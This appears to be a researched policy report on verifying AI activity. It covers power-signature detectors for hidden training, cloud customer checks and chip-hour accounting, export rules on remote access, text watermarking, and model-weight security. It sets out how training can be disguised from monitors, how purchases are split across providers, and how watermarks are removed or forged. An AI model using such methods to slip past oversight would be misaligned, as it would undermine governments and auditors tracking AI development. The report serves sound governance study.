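*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a detector that learns the electrical signature of the declared work, rather than that of training, and flags anything else. The verifier therefore doesn't have to predict every way to disguise training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 chip. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce nearly 2,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them. The rate is uncertain because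 the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

The detector's reliability depends on the quality of its recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would quickly notice the mistake. Contaminated recordings were more dangerous. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the training in one hidden run and raised no extra alarms on declared work. Inspectors must therefore supervise the recording, repeat it on several days, and test the detector with training that closely resembles the declared work.

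An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's detector was on alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared, ordinary non-AI tasks. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

#### Measuring a whole facility

Fitting a probe to every AI chip would take millions of devices. A meter on the main power supply would be far easier to install, but it mixes the signals from all the machines behind it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated power readings. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls at the same pace. Inference has no such steady rhythm.

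The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that tracks a drifting signal. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each observation lasted five minutes, so a site doing no forbidden training would trigger about three false alarms a day.

Only one of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried defeated the method. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. At that rate, matching the results of a 10^26-operation run would take roughly 2 to 4 × 10^26 operations, which would make the run longer or larger and therefore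 easier for other checks to detect.

Nobody has yet tried the method on the power supply of a real data centre. Because it detects only the rhythm of training, other work with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

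## What can cloud providers verify about their customers?

The sensors and recorders described so far are meant to check an operator who may be cheating. When a developer rents its chips, the operator is a separate company, the cloud provider. The provider owns the machines, controls the software that manages them, and already records how much each customer uses for billing.

In 2023 US cloud providers had no duty to check who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government impose one, modelled on the rules banks follow against money laundering. It would apply to customers whose total computation reached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. For these customers, the provider would:

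1. Identify the company, its directors and its board, and check the details against government registries.
2. Identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it.
3. Ask what the computing power is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets it.
4. Track usage, so that the checks begin before the customer reaches the threshold.
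5. Report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern.
6. Keep records of what it supplied or refused.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the identity checks to domestic developers and having providers check what customers say about their work. A provider could also withhold the chips for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

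Banking is a mixed precedent. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect a scheme for AI to be far less burdensome, because it would cover only a handful of customers at a few large providers.

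### What a provider knows, infers and cannot see

Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. The table summarises what they found.

| Information | Examples | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Very difficult or impossible |
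| Readings from the cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | The type and amount of work | Partly, by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | The type and amount of work | Partly, by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | What the customer is actually doing | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

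Providers already collect the first three kinds of information, and some collect the fourth. A provider therefore has better evidence of how much computing a customer bought than of who the customer is.

The last row shows the limit of what the provider can verify. The provider can't tell which data a developer trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test, because providers promise not to look at customers' code and data and design their systems to keep that promise. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues note that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

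### Counting chip-hours

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The provider converts chip-hours into FLOP by multiplying them by the number of operations each chip performs in an hour.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips running continuously, 1.6 times as many as in Amazon's 20,000-H100 cluster. The servers alone would draw about 41 megawatts. A provider that received the whole order would notice it, and very few customers would ever place one that large.

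Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires knowing how efficiently the customer uses the chips, which the bill doesn't show. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies only about 2.1 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. A provider that assumed this rate would convert the 69 million chip-hours into 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the customer was well below the threshold.

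A safer method is to assume that every chip runs at full speed. If 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second is 40% of the maximum, the customer could reach 10^26 FLOP after 28 million chip-hours, or 36 days into the run. A provider that started its checks by then would start before the customer could cross the threshold, but it would also check some customers who never came near it.

The result is an upper limit on the compute that any one piece of work could have used. The same 69 million chip-hours could have gone to one very large training run, hundreds of small ones, or a popular chatbot. Heim and colleagues call the method "compute accounting" and would combine it with evidence of what the chips were doing.

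### When a customer uses several providers

A developer who spread the example run evenly over ten providers would rent about 3,200 chips from each. Each provider would record 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of the threshold. Only someone who added up all ten records would know the run's total compute.

Banks call this problem "structuring". US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting large sums across several accounts or days. Congress then made the practice a crime.

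Some ways of splitting a training run leave traces that a single provider can see. If the developer used the ten providers one after another, each would supply all 32,000 chips for nine days. Each provider's total would still be a tenth of the threshold, but its computing rate would match that of a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record operations per second as well as total operations. If the ten clusters worked on the run at the same time, they would have to exchange data, and providers already meter traffic in and out of their clusters.

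Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch customers who divide their purchases. Because providers compete with each other, the government would need to explain how they could do this without breaking antitrust law. The shared records would also have to identify customers correctly. If a customer placed ten orders through ten front companies, adding up chip-hours by company name would not reveal the combined purchase, and providers would need to find the companies' common owner. Reliable chip-hour records are therefore of limited use without equally reliable identity checks, and identity is what customers can most easily falsify.

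### Telling training from other work

A provider can look for patterns in the readings it already collects to learn what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. They suggest that providers ask customers with large clusters to declare their work, compare the declaration with a classifier's output, and follow up when the two differ.

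As evidence that this could work, they cite a classifier that was 95% accurate across ten model architectures. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the underlying data contains only training jobs. Tang, Chen and colleagues released the data, which covers 3,430 jobs on Nvidia's older V100 chips, in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). The task was to tell from one minute of readings which of 26 neural networks, from ten families, was running. Their best result was 93%. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), which appears to be the source of the 95% figure, extended the same task. The figure shows that chip readings contain a lot of information about the work, but it doesn't measure how well a provider could separate training from everything else.

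Heim and colleagues also cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that an error rate of even 5% might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to the government. Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguised their work.

#### A test with disguised training

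Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in June in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They took nine basic readings once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, which the chip's management software already provides. More detailed monitoring can make a job take 13 to 54 times as long, but these readings do not slow it measurably.

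The classifier distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy, close to the 97% that *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports for a probe on the power cable. It correctly identified 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other jobs.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. This produced 20 families of disguise. To simulate a disguise that the provider has never seen, they left one family at a time out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on that family.

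The classifier's accuracy averaged 92% on unfamiliar disguises, or 95% excluding those designed by studying its weaknesses. Accuracy fell below 90% on five of the 20 families of disguises, and ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. Training is hard to hide completely because calculating how to adjust a model's weights takes about twice as many operations as running the model forwards, and those operations use energy.

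The hardest cases all involved a single GPU. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands. But the largest machine in the experiments had only eight GPUs, and nobody has published a similar test on a cluster large enough for the 10^26 run.

False alarms would still be common. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs that involve no training and ten that involve hidden training. At the error rates above, the classifier would flag about 31 of the 1,000 and nearly all of the ten, so only about one flag in four would be correct. If a good disguise cut detection to 43%, the provider would also miss more than half of the hidden training.

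Renting also makes the chip's readings harder to forge. In Rahman and Tajdari's cloud scenario, the provider controls the host computer and the customer controls only the software running on it, so the readings are trustworthy if the provider is honest. If the suspect owns the machines, the classifier works only with protected hardware, which nobody has built yet.

### US rules on renting chips

The US government adopted part of this approach in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast networking that was capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The order also called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers who used their services to train a frontier model and report them to the Commerce Department.

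The cluster rule would not have covered the 32,000 chips in the example. Assuming they ran at 40% of their maximum speed, their combined maximum would be 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, about a third of the limit. The developer would still have had to report the training run, but the order set out no method for checking the report.

In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, not only those training large models. A government advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised such a broad duty as ineffective against cyberattacks, harmful to privacy and bad for US competitiveness. The proposal would also have let the government restrict a foreign customer's access, but only in cases connected with malicious cyber activity. The new administration rescinded the order behind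 the proposal in January 2025.

#### From safety to export control

Since then, US rules on cloud access have mainly aimed to keep computing power from China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. But a Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could still rent them there.

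Members of Congress had tried to close this gap in July 2023 with a bill to stop anyone in China or Macau from using controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought it would take business from US cloud companies and push China to rely on its own technology. They preferred to monitor rented chips and restrict particular customers, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall a chip after it has been exported.

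The US government responded in November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will consider each application individually.

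Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may be unable to import more US chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power. An H100 scores about 15,800 under the usual export-control formula, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of these chips. That is about a fortieth of the number in the example, so the rule reaches much smaller users than the 2023 order did.

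This makes identity checks legally necessary for many foreign providers. Data centres must investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule depends on a customer's nationality, not on what the customer trains, so it doesn't replace the duty to report large training runs, which lapsed with the 2023 order.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

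This interim rule is open to public comment for 60 days, so its details may change. Congress may also limit remote access by law. Faisal reports that leaders agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the December defence bill alongside the chip-tracking provisions, and that the Act targets Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick backs that language.

### Who escapes the checks

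The main advantage of using cloud providers is that some checks can start now. Ansari rates billing records as currently deployable, along with workload classification where customers cooperate. Identity checks are rated "near-term", mainly because providers would have to coordinate. On-chip meters, by contrast, could take most of a decade to become widespread.

The rules do little about companies that own their chips. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. They would require a company to treat its own AI teams as customers, so that it could not avoid the rules by calling the work internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and outside checks are supposed to replace self-reporting. A partnership can create a similar conflict, since a provider that has invested in a developer may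 be reluctant to report it.

Intermediaries are harder to check because a customer may sublet its chips and a shell company may hide its owners. Avellar recommends using software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted firms, and comparing a customer's stated purpose with its real line of business. A company with no history in AI that wants thousands of chips would deserve questions. Avellar considers the ownership search useful before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

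The provider itself may be the intermediary. US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider with the unexplained gap in its chip inventory, of diverting chips. A dishonest provider's records are no more reliable than any other self-report, so a regulator would have to audit providers as well as customers. That would strain the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Avellar thinks would remain short of resources even with the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027.

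Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Egan and Heim note that most cloud providers are American, so the United States could start the scheme alone, but they expect it to need international support in the longer term. Washington's main leverage over foreign providers is their need for more US chips. That leverage will weaken if Chinese chips become a good substitute, and it is weaker over providers that already have all the chips they want.

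Privacy limits how far any government can take these checks. Egan and Heim would begin with chip-hours and ownership records because these reveal little about a customer's methods. Detailed server readings can reveal more. Foreign governments and companies may also stop using American providers if they think the US government is monitoring their work. A regulator that demanded access to code and data would learn more about the customers who stayed, but would probably drive away some of those it most wanted to observe.

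## What can a watermark prove about a model's output?

A cloud provider that promises not to look at its customers' work can't check what their models produce. But anyone who receives the output can examine it. If the developer has watermarked the output, a detector can look for the hidden pattern. Copying and pasting a text strips away everything except the words, so a text watermark has to lie in the choice of words.

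### How the mark gets into the text

To choose each token (a word or part of a word), a language model scores its whole vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to leave a pattern in these draws. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
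2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

In the main example the bonus was 2, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token over a red one by about 7.4. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words, one green and one red, it picks the green one 88% of the time. If a red word had a 99% chance before the bonus, the model still picks it at least 93% of the time, so the watermark rarely forces a bad choice.

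The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the two lists for each token and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test statistic, z, measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose γ is one half and a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them green. An unmarked text of that length would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. This text has 30 more than that, which is about 4.2 standard deviations, so z is about 4.2. An unmarked text would score at least that high roughly once in 100,000 times.

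Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text as watermarked when its z-score exceeded 4, a threshold that should produce about three false positives per 100,000 unmarked texts. They tested the detector on about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each, written by a small language model. The texts had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector flagged 98.4% of the texts.

Even a very low error rate matters at scale. An education authority that checked a million honest essays at this threshold would wrongly flag about 30. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), OpenAI gave false alarms at scale as one reason for not releasing a text watermark it had built.

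The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of repeated text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name many times will score too high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each pair of tokens only once.

### Why short or predictable text escapes detection

The same preference for green tokens gives weaker evidence in a shorter text, and the preference itself weakens when the model has little choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the choice. The table shows both effects for a model that picks green tokens 65% of the time when it has a free choice.

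| Text | Green tokens | z | How often an unmarked text would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all freely chosen | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 40 tokens, all freely chosen | 26 | 1.9 | About 1 in 35 |
| 200 tokens, half of them predetermined | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 60 |

Nobody should accuse a student on evidence that one in 35 honest essays would produce. A detector that keeps its strict threshold will miss the second and third texts. In the 2023 experiments, the missed texts were typically memorised passages that the model had reproduced almost word for word.

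### SynthID-Text

Google announced a text watermark for its own products in May 2024, in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). That October, its researchers published the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, and the company released the code. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a watermark should preserve meaning and quality, allow accurate detection, and work at large scale without much extra computation.

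SynthID-Text chooses each token through a kind of tournament. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens, usually four, determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a 1 three times in four. If they are the same token, it has a 1 only half the time. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the overall share of 1s as ½ + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that the two candidates are the same token. When two tokens each have a 50% chance, C is one half and the share is 62.5%. When one token has a 99% chance, the share is only about 50.5%, close to the 50% expected in unmarked text. The actual system adds more rounds to strengthen the signal.

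The method has two modes. The "distortionary" mode gives a stronger mark but somewhat reduces quality. The "non-distortionary" mode alters only the source of randomness and leaves the probabilities of any single response unchanged, though it can make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

Google tested the non-distortionary mode by watermarking some responses from its chatbot, Gemini, and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of unwatermarked responses. It found no statistically significant difference across nearly 20 million responses. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the trial itself, reported only aggregate results, and used the mode whose design should keep single responses from getting worse. The ratings also don't measure how well a detector works.

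Nemecek and colleagues measured detection by running the public code on two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of watermarked prose passages that were 200 tokens long and 56–59% of those that were 400.

These rates are much lower than the 98.4% from 2023, even though the detector allowed far more false alarms. One reason is that the earlier scheme changed the model's probabilities, which makes a stronger watermark. The studies also used different models, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector instead of the available trained one.

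The detector did little better than guessing on code. It ranked a watermarked program above an unmarked one 55–57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. The watermark had little effect on quality, however. It affected prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by 3.1 percentage points on Llama and did not fall on Gemma.

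Google still uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for its Claude models in August 2026. On 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, though six older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. In August, OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

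### What editing does to the evidence

Each piece of a SynthID-style mark depends on one token and the four before it, and survives only if all five remain unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, the share that survives is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. The detector can't distinguish the surviving pieces from the broken ones, so the signal shrinks to 59% of its strength. Delbianco and colleagues show that the text length needed for the same confidence grows with the inverse square of that share. The edited text would therefore have to be about 2.9 times as long, or more than nine times as long if 20% of the tokens were replaced.

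A provider could easily overstate how much editing its watermark tolerates. If it assumed that the detector could ignore the damaged pieces, it might certify that the watermark in a 4,000-token text would survive the replacement of 36% of the tokens. In Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, the true limit was about 20%.

They also simulated a detector with three possible verdicts: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive. They limited false attributions to about 1% of unmarked texts. The table shows how often the detector correctly confirmed a watermark.

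| Length in tokens | Tokens replaced | Marked texts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 24% |
| 3,200 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,600 | None | 88% |
| 1,600 | 40% | 3% |

The detector classified most of the remaining texts as inconclusive, which is the right answer when the evidence is weak. It did so because the researchers had calibrated it on texts with the same amount of editing. When they calibrated it on clean text and tested it on text with 15% of the tokens replaced, it wrongly reported "not supported" for 80% to 99.8% of the marked texts. A regulator should therefore ask what kind of text a provider used to calibrate its detector.

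The simulation covered only random word replacement in artificial text. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier tests on real models that watermarks largely survive light edits, weaken substantially under paraphrasing, and do not survive translation.

### The impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly damaging the quality of the output. It proves that no design can achieve this under two main conditions: the attacker can judge the quality of an output and can produce altered versions of it.

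Zhang and colleagues expect these conditions to become easier to meet as models improve. They also tested the idea on three existing schemes for language models and on schemes for models that handle images, and removed every watermark with only minor loss of quality.

The main reply is that the proof rules out only a guarantee against every such attacker, and most uses don't require one. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the result doesn't make every deployed watermark useless. Many people who pass on AI-written text don't try to hide its origin. Other researchers, including Golowich and Moitra, have since proved that particular schemes withstand specified kinds of editing. Their results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' proof because they assume limits on what the attacker may do.

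The attacker in the proof is realistic for an enforcement point, though, because any state, and probably most well-funded criminal groups, could obtain a language model able to judge and rewrite text. A watermark may be useful against careless or honest users, but an agreement between rival states could not rely on it. A watermark also could not cover anyone who runs a model from published weights, since that person can leave it out.

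A separate result by Sadasivan and colleagues, which Delbianco and colleagues also discuss, applies to every method of telling machine text from human text. Let d measure how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. The chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one cannot exceed ½ + d − d²/2. If d is 0.2, no detector can rank the pair correctly more than 68% of the time. A watermark increases d for anyone with the key, but editing the text reduces it again.

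### Forged marks and mistaken attribution

Forgery is the opposite failure, in which the detector finds a mark in text that the model never wrote. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that attackers can reverse-engineer certain schemes and then remove or fake the mark. Faking it creates false evidence against a provider or a user, whereas removing it leaves the text without a known source.

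A high z does not protect against forgery. The false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 applies only to writers who know nothing about the green list, and a forger has learned something about it. Using the same green list for every token, instead of making a new one each time, helps the mark survive editing but makes it easier to reverse-engineer.

A mark can also be misleading when nobody has forged it. Anthropic warns that text may carry Claude's mark because someone asked the model to translate or summarise it, even though the ideas came from a person. Proofreading can also leave a mark, but it is often too faint to detect because most of the words are still the author's. Someone may also have edited the text after the model produced it, so a detected mark doesn't show that the model wrote every sentence.

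A detected mark is evidence that a system whose provider had switched on the watermark processed the text at some point. If no mark is found, that shows nothing about where the text came from. A person may have written it, it may be too short or too heavily edited for detection, or it may come from a model with no watermark or a different key.

Neither result shows how capable the model is or how its developer trained it. Anthropic's list includes Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest available.

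### Signed provenance records

Images and other files can carry a different kind of evidence: a signed record, attached by software, that states where the file came from and can reveal whether somebody has tampered with it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for these records, also called Content Credentials. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Adobe, the BBC and several camera manufacturers use the standard.

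| | Text watermark | C2PA record |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The choice of words | Data attached to the file |
| Type of evidence | Statistical; stronger in longer text | A digital signature, which is either valid or not |
| Who can check it | Usually only someone with the secret key | Anyone with a C2PA tool |
| What can destroy it | Heavy rewriting | Screenshots, conversion to another format, re-saving |

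A valid signature is much better evidence than a watermark z-score of 4, because faking it would normally require the signer's private key. But the signed record is also easier to lose than a watermark, often by accident, and copying a passage out of a document leaves the record behind. As with a watermark, a missing record doesn't show whether a model produced the text.

Watermarks and signed records are most useful together, although they can disagree. Nemecek and colleagues point out that editing a file may leave it with a signed record that contradicts the watermark in its text. An inspector would then have to work out which part someone had changed.

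### Who can run the detector?

A public detector would let schools, newspapers and regulators check text themselves. The 2023 scheme allows this, but publishing its key would also reveal which tokens are green, making the watermark easier to remove and to forge. Some newer schemes use a secret key to add the mark and a public key to detect it, so anyone can check a text but only the provider can mark it. Google and Anthropic use SynthID-Text, which requires the secret key for detection.

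If the detector is secret, the provider decides who may use it, where to set the threshold and how to handle complaints. Nemecek and colleagues object that someone whose text is wrongly flagged can challenge the result only through that same provider. They want providers to publish their detectors' error rates, and they want an independent way to dispute results.

They also want auditors to examine how providers manage their keys. If a provider gave each customer a separate key, it could identify which customer a text came from by finding the key that matched. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user. No outsider can confirm this from the text alone, because text watermarked with separate customer keys would look the same.

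#### Testing for a watermark without the key

Outsiders will find it hard even to confirm that a model has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says has one. In the test, the model is asked to repeat a short phrase and a string of digits, then add one of four words at random. A watermark makes that choice depend on the tokens just before it, so the model should favour the same word after certain digits, whatever phrase comes first.

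The test detected SynthID-Text on a model Desyatirikov controlled. It found nothing on Fable in any of ten configurations. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text does not mark a choice when the same preceding tokens have appeared before. If a provider's software counts the user's prompt as part of that history, a model that copies digits from the prompt will leave the next word unmarked. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on his own model, where the test missed an active watermark.

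Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to compose the string of digits itself. The share of responses using Fable's most common word now varied by 57 percentage points between strings, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that did not yet have watermarks. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some strings than for others, which could have distorted the result. The test was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance.

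By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked. Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 to 47 points, with a pattern very similar to Fable's and no refusals. The test still found nothing in Haiku 4.5. An unmarked model from another developer produced a variation of 59 points.

Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most likely explanation for the Fable result, but thinks only the provider's detector could show whether its responses carry one. An external test of this kind could therefore wrongly clear or accuse a provider.

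Access to detectors has improved since then. As of 3 December, Anthropic was offering its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, independent researchers and some other groups. A regulator could generate its own text with Claude, submit it and count how often the detector found the mark. This would be better than guessing from outside, but the regulator would still be relying on a detector run by the company it is inspecting.

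### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in making watermarking a legal duty. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as synthetic. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply to tools that help with standard editing without substantially changing the material.

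Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. That period has ended, and Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations that publish AI content must separately label deepfakes, as well as text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

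A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The Commission considers the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but providers that don't follow it have to show that their own methods are adequate.

The code generally calls for both a signed record and a watermark, but accepts a single method for free-form text, which can't reliably carry a record. Signatories must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens. At that length, Nemecek and colleagues' detector detected only 39% of unedited prose, so a provider can meet the marking rule even if most of its short texts can't be detected. Delbianco and colleagues warn against treating the duty to mark as a promise that detection will work.

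The code also lets providers restrict access to text detectors while unreliable results could mislead people, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can use them. Signatories must make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September, each provider had its own scheme and keys, with no shared way to check a text against all of them.

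California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't require marks in text. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require hidden labels in a file's metadata and visible labels on content that might confuse the public. They encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, so a Chinese provider can comply without watermarking the words themselves.

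## Can anyone verify that model weights have not been copied?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can avoid the watermark and most of the other checks, because they have no training run to report and need relatively few chips.

Suppose two states agree to cap the size of training runs, and inspectors confirm that both comply. One state could still steal a model that the other trained before the cap without breaking the limit. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well developers guard the models they already have.

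### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report graded a developer's defences by the attackers they would probably stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

| Level | Attackers the defences can probably stop |
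|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

SL4 and SL5 concern much the same attackers, chiefly the cyber agencies of powerful states, but differ in how badly the attacker wants the model. RAND worded SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, describing a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop such attacks.

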